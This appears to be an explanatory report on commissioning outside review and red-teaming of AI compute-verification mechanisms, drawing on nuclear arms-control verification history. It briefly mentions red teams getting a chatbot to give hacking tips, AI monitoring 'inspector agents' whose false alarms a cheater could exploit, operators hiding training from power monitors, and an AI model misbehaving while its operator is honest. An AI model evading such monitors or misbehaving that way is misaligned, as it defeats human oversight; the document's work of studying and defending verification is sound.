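Designers who test their own mechanism mostly try attacks they have already thought of. Kimpson reported openly where his power monitor failed, but he chose the five strategies for hiding training from it himself, and an outsider might have started with a different one. Governance organisations need outsiders even more, because they often recommend mechanisms that nobody on their staff has the skills to break.

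A governance organisation can ask for four kinds of review. In peer comment, it circulates a draft and asks for reactions. In a paper design review, specialists study the design documents in detail, usually for a fee. In paid red-teaming, a hired team attacks a working prototype. In an open competition, anyone may attack, and the organiser pays prizes for successful attacks.

| Kind of review | When it fits | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
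|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer comment | From the first draft | Vague claims, missing adversaries, impractical demands | Faults that take days of work to find | Staff time |
| Paper design review | Once the design is specific enough to be wrong | Unstated trust assumptions, errors in the protocol | Faults in the code, wiring or manufacture | Specialists' fees for days or weeks |
| Paid red-teaming | Once a prototype works | Faults in what the engineers built, and what an attack costs | Attacks beyond the team's skills, time or instructions | A prototype, and a team for weeks or months |
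| Open competition | Once many people can copy or reach the target | Attacks from people the organiser wouldn't have thought to hire | Attacks that need rare equipment, or that the finder prefers to keep secret | Prizes and judging |

Firms paid to attack hardware rarely publish their prices. One published figure comes from a competition to attack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, reports a prize pool of $171,800. That excludes a lot of labour, including work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to calibrate the automated judging and reviewed every appeal by hand.

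Before outsiders can attack a hardware proposal, someone has to pay for a device to attack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device for its traffic-hashing scheme would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If that means four engineers for three months, each costing an employer $250,000 a year, the device would cost about $250,000, and the attack would cost extra. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024. A grant-maker on that scale could pay to build and attack several prototypes, but a small think tank probably couldn't pay for one.

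Any organisation can afford to ask peers for comments, but those peers often share the writer's assumptions. Baker and colleagues published their report as a working paper to invite informal review, and they thank 36 people for feedback or discussion. At least six of them have written verification proposals or led sessions on them. Such readers are good at spotting existing literature that a proposal has overlooked. They are less likely to question what the whole field takes for granted, which is one reason the interviews with outside security experts were valuable.

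### Criticism on the drawing board

Naci Cankaya of MIRI tried to attract a wider group of critics with *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published on 23 June 2026. Cankaya cites Cunningham's law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. In the draft, Cankaya makes firm assertions, puts questions to specialists throughout and asks for red-teaming "on the drawing board" before anybody tries it in a laboratory.

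The proposed system collects evidence much as the traffic-hashing scheme does, and judges it separately. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply computers they trust. The computers rerun the declared work, and a verdict leaves the isolated area only if they all agree. Both sides watch the outgoing signal through optical splitters, simple glass parts that split the light from one fibre into several.

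This design does not need any chip that both sides trust. The parts both sides must inspect are analogue, and Cankaya wants operators to be able to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months.

Cankaya calls the threat model under-developed and says it would benefit most from the help of cybersecurity experts. Its questions include how much hidden computing would defeat a treaty's purpose, and how both sides could settle whether an alarm came from cheating or a fault.

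In the comments on the LessWrong version, one reader objected that rerunning work exactly would require every piece of software in a data centre to behave identically each time, so operators would move serious work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya, who had tested this, replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training.

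Two readers brought up the problem of false alarms. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the sampled records and look for forbidden uses. If these agents often flag innocent work, a cheater doesn't need to evade them, because the verifier will learn to ignore the alarms. This seems to be the most serious criticism in the thread. The draft leaves the investigation of alarms largely to politics, but no negotiated procedure can work well if the detector's false-alarm rate is too high.

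Another reader noticed that the threat model covers two hostile groups of people but not an AI model that misbehaves while its operator is honest. Someone else raised the problem of undeclared data centres, which Cankaya agreed is important but treats as out of scope.

These criticisms cost MIRI almost nothing and arrived before anyone had bought equipment. But reviewers of a paper design have no working system to attack. The commenters could argue that inspector agents would raise too many false alarms, but they could not measure how many. Without measurements, a designer can answer a general objection with a general reassurance, and the disagreement can go unresolved.

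Organisations can reduce this problem by giving reviewers something small to attack. Kimpson took his measurements on a chip and sensors that Amodo provided, and cites Amodo's "Side Channel Cloud", a set of instrumented AI chips for security research. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free access to a test site in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. The site has one equipment cabinet and is not guaranteed to have AI chips, so it suits tests of cabling, power and access controls better than tests of AI workloads.

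### Commissioning an attack

Suppose a think tank recommends that inspectors fit sealed power meters to racks of AI chips and check the seals every month. It has funding for a prototype and wants outsiders to attack it.

The organisation first needs to choose a claim specific enough for attackers to disprove. For example, it could claim that an operator can't make the meter under-report a rack's energy use by more than 5% over a month without leaving signs that the monthly inspection would find. The attackers would disprove this if they hid 6% and the inspector noticed nothing. A claim like "the meter is secure" is too vague for them to know when they have succeeded. The policy staff have to set the 5% limit, because it depends on how much hidden work would matter.

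The think tank then names the adversary in the threat model. A hired team can't match a state's money or time, but the think tank can partly make up for this by giving the team what a state would eventually discover. It can hand over the design documents and several spare meters to take apart. Cankaya points out that a real attacker could practise in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that had proved reliable.

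The think tank needs to set the scope of the attack carefully. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers exploit the weakest link, whatever kind of component it is. If the think tank lets the team attack only the meter's software, a good result won't show whether the seal is secure. But a team can't bribe real inspectors or cut power to a data centre that is serving customers. Professional red teams work under written rules of engagement, which set out what the team may touch and when it has to stop. The final report should list every route that the rules excluded.

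The scope also determines whom to hire. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on traditional cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the first group described an attack on an AI component, and none of the second described the preparation and scanning stages that are routine in cybersecurity. Testing the power meter requires someone who understands electronics, someone who can open seals, and someone who knows what AI workloads look like, and one firm may not have all three.

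The attackers' independence depends on who selects them, who writes the test plan and under what conditions they are paid. The think tank should pay the same fee whatever the team finds. If the meter's builder sees the test plan first, they can strengthen the parts it lists. Having a university laboratory write the plan avoids this, provided the laboratory had no part in designing the meter.

The team also needs access, which a think tank often can't grant because somebody else owns the equipment. A serious test can involve extensive access. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without any safeguards, internal policy guidance and its own monitoring models. The equivalent for the meter would be the circuit design, the software source code, a test rack and the inspectors' checklist. A manufacturer that refuses to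 provide these should at least have to say so in the published report.

The next step is to fix the faults the attackers found. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute's red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. The institute shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. A governance organisation should keep part of its budget, perhaps a quarter, so that the same team can attack the repaired version. Some faults will be too expensive to repair. The organisation can then change the policy instead, for example by replacing monthly inspections with weekly ones or raising the 5% to 15%, and say plainly that the claim has become weaker.

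A governance organisation and its outside testers should agree on publishing the results before testing begins, because afterwards somebody will usually have a reason to object. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, and found 139 new ways to make them fail. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the agency never released the results. A written commitment to publish might not have overcome the reported political pressure, but people could at least have seen that the agency broke it.

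### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing has set up a commission of this kind, on a scale that a think tank could study in detail. The company announced in summer 2026 that it was building a testbed inside an unnamed government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute runs AI clusters for domestic users and has agreed to host verification equipment alongside its live work.

The first version adds equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and tests three claims:

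- **Where the chips are.** A control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the low-level software and gives the server an identity that auditors can match to a place.
- **How the operator uses them.** A device in the cluster compares measurements, such as power use and network activity, with a signed list of declared jobs.
- **Which model is loaded.** Trusted execution environments on the processors and AI chips produce attestation reports.

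A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic monitor the connection to the outside. They record measurements of the traffic without keeping a copy of its contents. If the evidence fits the declared jobs, the system issues a signed receipt containing a hash that links it to earlier receipts.

Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the host institute controls the attack and sets the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. The red team will try several kinds of attack, including replacing low-level software, forging attestation reports, falsifying power readings, hiding network traffic, exploiting side channels and physically tampering with the machines. Lucid and the institute agree on publication rules before testing, and negative findings are published along with positive ones. Lucid presents this separation between building and attacking the system as one of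 its main contributions, and cites Amodo's view that adversarial testing is among the least developed parts of the field.

The separation is strong but incomplete. The institute operates the cluster, so it is in the prover's position while also directing the attackers. It would know its own weak points, which helps, but it might be reluctant to publish an attack that embarrassed its security staff. Lucid chose the first three claims, although it invites companies, governments and security researchers to suggest more urgent ones.

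The project has four acceptance targets. Power-based estimates of computation should be within 10% of H100 benchmarks. The system should detect unauthorised movement of the chips and network traffic above an approved limit. Lucid should fix every high- or critical-severity vulnerability found in the tests.

These targets are useful for a pilot but loose for a treaty. A 10% error on 16 chips is less than two chips' worth of work, but on a 100,000-chip cluster it is 10,000 chips' worth if the errors all lean the same way. Benchmarks also measure accuracy only when the operator cooperates. In Kimpson and colleagues' threat model, the operator controls the number formats, the chip's clock speed and its idle states, and could choose settings that make the estimate wrong. The red team's attempts to falsify power readings will therefore be more informative than the benchmark figure.

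The detection targets don't include a detection rate. If the red team moved a server 30 times and the system noticed every time, it could still be missing up to about 10% of moves, because a system with that miss rate would pass 30 trials in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

Lucid lists several limits and says the system is not ready for a treaty. Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest parts are the number of devices operators would have to place in the data path and confirming that they installed them correctly. The system can measure and limit side channels but can't remove them, and it doesn't cover undeclared computers.

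The project is due to last 18 months, until about the start of 2028. Lucid does not appear to have published any test results yet. By the end of the project, it plans to release the design, the format for declaring jobs, the red team's methods and the vulnerability reports. The methods may be more useful to other organisations than the equipment, since a think tank could adapt the test plan and publication rules for a different mechanism.

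### Pilots, red teams and public competitions

Baker and colleagues propose a sequence for this work across the whole field. Engineers would first develop mechanisms and run pilots. World-class red teams would then attack the mechanisms, through an international competition run by NIST or through intelligence agencies. Manufacturing and adoption would come last. The best attackers and the manufacturers have limited time, and this order keeps them from using it on designs that a simpler test would have eliminated.

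Lucid's testbed belongs between the first two stages. It is an imperfect substitute for the second because the 18 months include building time and the attackers' budget is not public. An intelligence agency would bring more skill but might keep a good attack for its own use. A public competition gives people a reason to reveal what they find.

NIST has run public competitions in cryptography since 1997, when it asked for a replacement for the ageing US encryption standard. It accepted 15 candidate designs from researchers in several countries, who then spent years attacking each other's work. In 2000 NIST picked a Belgian design, now known as AES, which protects much of the world's internet traffic. Each team had a reason to break its rivals' designs, and NIST did not need to identify the right reviewers in advance.

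In 2016, NIST called for cryptographic methods that would also resist attack by quantum computers. One submission, SIKE, let two parties agree on a secret key using the mathematics of elliptic curves. Cryptographers had known its core idea since 2011, and Microsoft offered a $50,000 prize for breaking a deliberately small version. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack. It took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor to recover the key of the smallest version submitted for standardisation. The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, so the weakness had been there from the beginning.

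The competition worked in that it exposed the flaw before NIST had made SIKE a standard. But the fact that SIKE went 11 years without being broken didn't prove it was secure. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of discovering a particular flaw, it has a 31% chance of going undiscovered for 11 years (0.9¹¹). The chance of discovery depends on how many people are looking and whether they know the relevant mathematics, and the organisers can't observe either very well.

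Verification hardware would be harder to put through this process. Anyone with a computer can attack an algorithm, but contestants need a physical device to try opening its enclosure. A competition with 200 teams would need hundreds of devices, or would have to restrict most teams to remote attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends such contests for assessing how well AI systems withstand attack. Its example is the Gray Swan contest on AI agents, which, like algorithms, are easier to test this way because the organiser can give thousands of people access at once.

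An organiser could start by inviting outsiders to attack the parts of a verification system that are easy to copy, such as the protocol for committing to records or the software that classifies power readings. A few funded teams could attack the physical parts.

### Bought reviews and useful secrets

The organisation that wants a favourable review usually chooses and pays the reviewer. A consultant who hopes for another contract has reason to be gentle, and a narrow scope can produce a clean report without anyone lying. Readers also overstate modest findings, so "the team did not defeat the seal in six weeks" becomes "independent experts found the seal secure" by the time it reaches a minister.

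The think tank can't prevent this entirely, but it can publish the brief with the result and agree with the team on one sentence that anyone may quote. For the power meter, that sentence might be: "Five people with 30 working days each, the full design and four spare meters failed to hide 5% of a rack's energy use; they did not test the factory or the inspectors." Readers can then see what a better-funded attacker might try next.

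Publishing a mechanism's weaknesses could help someone cheat. Baker and colleagues note that openness lets both sides test and trust a mechanism, but also helps a prover find ways around it, especially if there isn't time to make it airtight. They suggest that the public might vet some details while the parties keep others secret, so that known and unknown checks both deter cheating.

Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the manufacturer first, allow time for a repair, and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It works less well when there is no repair. Sinha and colleagues discuss Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that manufacturers can reduce but not generally remove, and recommend longer disclosure periods for such flaws. For a verification mechanism, a reasonable rule is to publish promptly that a claim has failed and which class of attack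 defeated it, and to delay the details of how the attack works until operators have repaired or replaced the devices.

A state that plans to cheat could probably find many of these weaknesses by testing replicas, but policy researchers and negotiators usually could not. So keeping a failure secret would often leave the honest parties worse informed than the cheat. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a device already used in thousands of racks than for a prototype, which is another reason to test early.

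### AI models as reviewers

Small organisations can now get a cheap first attack on a proposal from an AI model. A researcher can ask it to list the proposal's unstated assumptions, check the arithmetic or suggest ways an operator could cheat on the test, and get an answer within minutes. AI agents can solve most ordinary hacking puzzles, so they could also attack a prototype's software if the organisation has a safe copy. They can't open an enclosure or judge how a seal looks after someone has lifted it.

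*Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (2026) shows both the promise and the difficulty of outside analysis. ML-KEM is the key-exchange standard that came out of the NIST competition in which SIKE failed. Two engineers, neither with an academic post in the relevant branch of cryptography, studied how often the method fails to produce a matching key. They had some families of AI models propose arguments and others attack them, and checked the results with exact calculations and programs. One of the engineers also read the whole mathematical argument step by step.

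Both engineers acknowledge that this does not replace review by specialists and that no specialist had yet reviewed the manuscript, so a reader cannot tell whether the result is right. Using several model families helps if they make different mistakes, but models that learned from the same literature may all miss what it missed, as SIKE's designers and reviewers did for years.

One reader of Cankaya's draft remarked that Cunningham's law assumes checking an answer is much easier than producing one, which no longer fully holds now that language models exist. A think tank could receive 50 plausible objections to its power meter, most of them wrong, and an engineer might need a week to sort them. The think tank should ask for evidence with each objection, such as a calculation or a simulated meter reading that someone else can reproduce.

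Organisations can test an AI reviewer before relying on it. An engineer plants ten flaws in a copy of a proposal, and the organisation records how many the model finds and how many nonexistent flaws it reports. The planted flaws have to be new, because the model may have been trained on published ones. If the model finds eight and reports three that don't exist, the organisation can use it to clean up a draft before paying a specialist. The two it missed would give a rough idea of what the specialist should look for.

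Sending a prototype's unrepaired weaknesses to a commercial AI service discloses sensitive information to a company that the rule might regulate. This hardly matters for early drafts that the organisation intends to publish anyway. The organisation should use a model that runs on its own computers for a red team's findings, even if that model is weaker.

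## Does the training of physicists for arms-control verification offer a model?

Few people can review an AI verification proposal properly, because few know both the hardware and the politics. Nuclear arms control once had a similar shortage. Physicists understood bombs and reactors and diplomats understood treaties, but negotiators needed people who could judge whether one state would notice another's cheating. From the 1970s, several American universities trained physicists for this work.

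### How physicists moved into policy

Some physicists took part in nuclear policy from the start. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 68 Manhattan Project colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan, as Gronlund (2023) recounts in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences let Soviet and Western scientists meet as individuals rather than government representatives. These scientists learned politics by practising it, and some advised governments. By the early 1970s the wartime generation was ageing. In 1973 the Ford Foundation gave $4.5 million for university research and teaching on arms control, partly to train successors. Harvard received the largest share.

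Frank von Hippel and Harold Feiveson founded Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security the next year. Von Hippel was a theoretical physicist who had taught at Stanford. Feiveson had a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in public affairs. From 1963 to 1967 he worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he wrote the first draft of the inspection article in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the program's *In Memoriam*.

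Many of the people who moved into policy had decided to do so before anyone trained them. Von Hippel's physics students at Stanford included Ernest Moniz, later US Secretary of Energy, and John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel denies that they followed his example and credits the Vietnam War, which he says made them all question how they would spend their lives. A university can offer places to people unsettled by such an event, though it can't arrange one. The AI company employees who asked for verification tools in July 2026 may be a comparable group.

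*Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (Mian and von Hippel, 2023) describes Princeton's method as an apprenticeship. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors, most of them scientists, analyse current policy questions alongside senior researchers, and some of these collaborations last a career. Recent members came from 14 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Former members work in universities, governments, international organisations and campaign groups, and some have founded similar programmes elsewhere. Mian and von Hippel wrote this account for the website of one of their funders, and it doesn't include the number of trainees who left the field.

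One of the programme's early successes shows what an apprentice could learn there. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can also be used in bombs. Von Hippel doubted that this security risk alone would stop governments from building the plants, so he studied their economics and found that they would make sense only if uranium became far more expensive. According to Hand's *Worriers and Optimists*, this convinced the Carter administration, and the United States gave up reprocessing. Von Hippel needed technical skill to do the calculation, but he also had to know which argument would persuade officials.

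Private foundations paid for much of the programme. MacArthur gave it more than $18 million between 2001 and 2023, or about $800,000 a year. This paid for training and for projects such as an international panel on the materials used in nuclear weapons, which began with a $2.2 million grant (The Daily Princetonian, *University receives grant for panel on nukes*, 2005). But few grants lasted long. Carnegie Corporation's list of grants, *Princeton University*, shows five for the programme's research and training between December 2017 and December 2025, each lasting 24 to 30 months. Each new grant began before the last one ended or within a few days of it. Princeton's long-term funding therefore depended on its funders renewing short grants.

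In the mid-1980s, Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control started a fellowship for mid-career scientists, because few had a chance to learn the politics of arms control. Sidney Drell, the physicist who co-directed the centre, wanted to "restock the talent pool" of scientists who could criticise policy or advise on it, as Spangenburg reported in *How to Study Arms Control*. The astronaut and physicist Sally Ride joined after leaving NASA. Another fellow, Benoit Morel, was a 38-year-old particle theorist who chose not to return to theoretical research in Europe. About half the science fellows made similar career changes.

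The University of California's summer programme on public policy and nuclear threats is much shorter. The university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation runs it, and the timetable in *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2025) covers 11 days in July. Participants heard a lecture on how nuclear devices work before the one on deterrence. Later lectures covered the law of war, nuclear forensics and the main nuclear states, and one 90-minute session covered how inspectors monitor nuclear fuel. On the last day, participants worked through a simulated crisis and presented their solutions.

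Ten of the 29 participants worked at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, including an explosives engineer, a statistician and the head of public affairs. Most of the others were graduate students or young policy staff. They ate dinner together in small groups, so a student of international relations could spend an evening asking a weapons engineer basic questions. An organiser could easily copy this for AI, with chip designers in place of the Los Alamos staff.

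### Measuring a nuclear test

A dispute over measurement showed the value of these people. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They didn't ratify it until 1990 because they disagreed about how to check a test's size. The Soviet government wanted to use distant seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground. The US government wanted to measure the shock wave at close range with a cable in a shaft beside the test, which meant sending its people to Soviet test sites.

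The seismic method was difficult because the same explosion produces stronger signals through some kinds of rock than others. Seismologists use formulas such as *magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)*, where *a* depends on the rock. An analyst who sets *a* too low by 0.3 overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful test of 100 kilotons appears to be about 250 kilotons. An American who assumed that Soviet rock carried vibrations as poorly as the rock in Nevada could wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

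By then, scientists on both sides were in regular contact. In 1983, President Reagan announced plans for a missile defence in space. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, responded by organising a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote an open letter to American scientists. Von Hippel, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote back, and the two groups began to visit each other. These contacts were unlikely to change policy until March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev, whom Velikhov advised, became the Soviet leader. That August, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests.

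The Reagan administration did not join him and asked how anyone could know that the tests had stopped. Velikhov then suggested that private scientists monitor the test sites. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is one source for what followed. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to take on the project at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. He didn't know any seismologists, but Charles Archambeau, a seismic expert at the same workshop, helped to find some. The team reached Kazakhstan with its equipment on 9 July. Gorbachev later told Velikhov that opposition in the Soviet leadership might force them to cancel the project, and Velikhov replied that the team was already there.

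The American and Soviet seismologists set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They chose instruments that recorded high frequencies, which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and used chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock carried vibrations. Two years later, Soviet seismologists went to Nevada.

Gronlund writes that von Hippel, Velikhov, Cochran and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev then proposed a way to settle the treaty dispute. Each country would carry out a nuclear test, and teams from both countries would measure each test by both methods. The governments did this in 1988 in the Joint Verification Experiment, which showed that the seismic method worked. The ratified treaty relied on seismic monitoring, with close-range measurement in certain circumstances. Gronlund says it is no overstatement to say that a few scientists were responsible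 for ratification.

That may still give them too much credit. Gronlund has long worked among these scientists, and most of the other details come from the participants. Gorbachev wanted an agreement, and the treaty came into force as the Cold War was ending. Without him the scientists would probably have had no test site to visit. But when he created the opportunity, they already had contacts, a proposal and the people to carry it out.

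Von Hippel and Cochran did not need to be seismologists to identify the claim that both governments doubted, find specialists who could test it and arrange for each side to see the evidence. Governance researchers need to be able to commission a review of an AI mechanism in the same way.

The scientists repeated this approach in 1989. US negotiators had refused to discuss limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, partly because, they said, nobody could tell these missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. Velikhov borrowed a Soviet warship, the *Slava*, for a day, and a neutron detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead on board from up to 70 metres away. Von Hippel and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and visits get much more attention from governments than papers do.

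In 1990 they published a plan for checking that a state had dismantled its warheads. The US Department of Energy replied that this would be of doubtful value because nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had, an objection that AI verification researchers will recognise. Steve Fetter, a physicist in the group, offered a partial answer. Neutrons in a plutonium reactor slowly change the trace elements in its graphite, so a graphite sample shows roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made in total. Inspectors could compare that figure with the state's declaration. A US laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but no treaty uses it.

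### Checking a warhead without looking inside

The best example of combining physics with cryptography came much later. To count stored warheads under a treaty, inspectors must confirm that an object presented as a warhead is one, but its owner can't let them measure it because the measurements would reveal the design. Engineers had tried to solve this with information barriers, sealed devices that measure the object and display only "valid" or "invalid". But the owner may suspect that the device stores the secrets, and the inspector may suspect that the owner has rigged it to display "valid". AI chips pose the same problem when neither side trusts the other's hardware.

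Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, mentioned the problem over lunch to David Dobkin, a computer scientist, who told him that computer science had a name for this, a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser read about the subject and began working with Boaz Barak, a cryptographer at Microsoft, and Robert Goldston, a fusion physicist. They published their design in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested a version of it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

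The method compares objects with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector might choose one from a deployed missile, where a fake would be of no use to its owner. Neutrons pass through the object and reach a row of detectors behind it. These are tubes of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles, and they contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. A dense part of the warhead lets fewer neutrons through, so the number of bubbles in each tube would normally show the warhead's structure. The owner hides this by putting bubbles into the tubes beforehand:

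1. The owner measures a genuine warhead in private and works out how many bubbles each tube would gain.
2. The owner uses neutrons to preload each tube with enough bubbles to bring the total up to an agreed number, such as 1,000.
3. The owner brings one set of preloaded tubes for each object, including the reference warhead.
4. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object.
5. Both sides monitor the neutron source while the tubes are exposed, then count the bubbles.

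The numbers below are invented to show how this works with three tubes.

| Tube | Preloaded bubbles | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 350 | 850 |

With a genuine warhead, every total is about 1,000, which the inspector knew before the test. The inspector can detect the fake from the totals in tubes A and C. Bubble counts vary at random by roughly the square root of the average, here about 32, so a total of 1,200 is far too high to be chance.

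The random variation could also leak secrets. If the owner put exactly 700 bubbles into tube A, only the 300 added by the warhead would vary, by about 17 from one test to the next. After many tests, an inspector could work out the 300 from the size of this variation. Preloading with neutrons avoids the problem because the 700 varies too. The variances add up to 1,000 in every tube, so all the totals vary by the same amount.

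The inspector assigns the sets of tubes at random because an owner with a fake warhead could prepare a set to match it. Suppose there is one reference warhead and one fake. The owner needs the honest set to go to the reference and the doctored set to go to the fake, which has a one in two chance of happening. The chance of it happening in five rounds out of five is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

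With more objects, the owner's chances of cheating undetected fall faster. Suppose nine of ten objects are fake and the test wrongly passes a mismatched object 10% of the time. The owner escapes detection if the one honest set happens to go to the reference (a 10% chance) or if the test misses the mismatch. Philippe and colleagues put the total chance at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second round cuts it to less than 4%. As in the sampling of an AI operator's log, the owner has to commit before the inspector chooses.

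An owner who cheats also risks revealing secrets, because if the sets and the objects don't match, the pattern in the tubes shows something about how they differ.

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on five arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes, one of which matched the reference, using seven detectors and a neutron beam. The method could confirm a match without revealing the pattern, and it could tell significantly different patterns apart. The test used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it showed that the principle works but not that inspectors could use it on a real warhead. The method also can't show that the reference warhead is genuine or that the state has no hidden warheads.

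Specialists from several fields quickly reviewed the proposal together, which rarely happens with AI mechanisms. The paper appeared on 26 June 2014, and on 3 September Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, held a tabletop exercise to explore it. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, describes a joint review by specialists in radiation instruments, cryptography and arms-control verification, all of whom Sandia already employed. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) note that cryptographers outside government also took up the problem.

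Governments have not needed the method so far. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Goldston told Davinroy that the work was a matter of "Wait and Hurry Up", because politicians might suddenly ask what the researchers had ready. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, gave the project $3.5 million over five years to work towards a prototype.

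### What Baker draws from nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) asks whether this history gives grounds for optimism about AI. It reviews treaties that stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limit US and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system that states widely adopted has had no known major failure.

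The first standard inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret ones. This weaker system failed in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, many states agreed to give inspectors wider access. AI proposals that leave finding undeclared data centres to somebody else rely on the same assumption.

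Baker considers treaties on the training of large models with specialised chips. For each likely objection, he asks whether nuclear verification ever overcame one as serious. On secrecy, for example, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through a soft cover that hid the warheads' shape. On cost, he estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. He concludes that the main difficulties would be manageable if governments and researchers developed two things in advance: affordable and secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited verification system that they could extend when the political opportunity came.

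This optimism depends on completing the first preparation, which contains most of the technical problem. The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it seems, because few states have tried to cheat the strongest systems. Baker describes the wider inspection powers that followed the Iraqi case as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. He also lists environmental sampling as a major difference between the two fields. Inspectors can find traces of uranium on a swab, but a training run leaves no comparable residue.

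Even a limited inspection system would help train people, because its staff would learn which methods work while the stakes were still low. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and moved on to other facilities over several decades.

### Would the training work for AI?

The most obvious obstacle to copying these programmes is that Princeton and Stanford taught policy to scientists. Most AI governance researchers who need security knowledge come from policy and would have to learn a technical field, and the nuclear record contains much less evidence about that. It does support fellowships that bring security engineers into policy. For policy researchers, the closest precedent is the California summer programme, but 11 days of lectures can only prepare them to ask engineers better questions.

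Personal ties across borders look worth copying. Von Hippel first met Velikhov in 1983, before anyone could know that Velikhov would soon advise a Soviet leader who wanted agreements. It would help rival governments negotiating over AI if some of their engineers already knew one another. But the circumstances were unusual. Von Hippel says it was no accident that Velikhov and Sagdeev were both fusion physicists. Nobody expected fusion to make money soon, so it was the most open area of physics, and both men spoke good English and had travelled widely. Chip designers, by contrast, work in one of the most commercially valuable industries, and governments restrict what they can share.

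Many of the scientists also had inside experience of weapons programmes. Richard Garwin, who met Soviet counterparts on a US National Academy of Sciences committee, had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. Velikhov had reviewed missile-defence proposals for the Soviet leadership. A new doctoral student can't acquire that experience, though theorists with no weapons background, such as von Hippel and Morel, still did useful work. In AI, the equivalent insiders work for developers and chip makers, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from using what they know.

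The nuclear scientists also had governments as customers. When Princeton's programme began, international inspectors were already visiting reactors. Test-ban monitoring now has an international network of about 300 sensor stations, and the organisation that runs it allocated about $100 million to verification in 2020. Governments also paid for much of the laboratory work, including the later warhead experiment reported in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). AI verification has no inspectorate to hire its graduates, and security engineers can earn more elsewhere.

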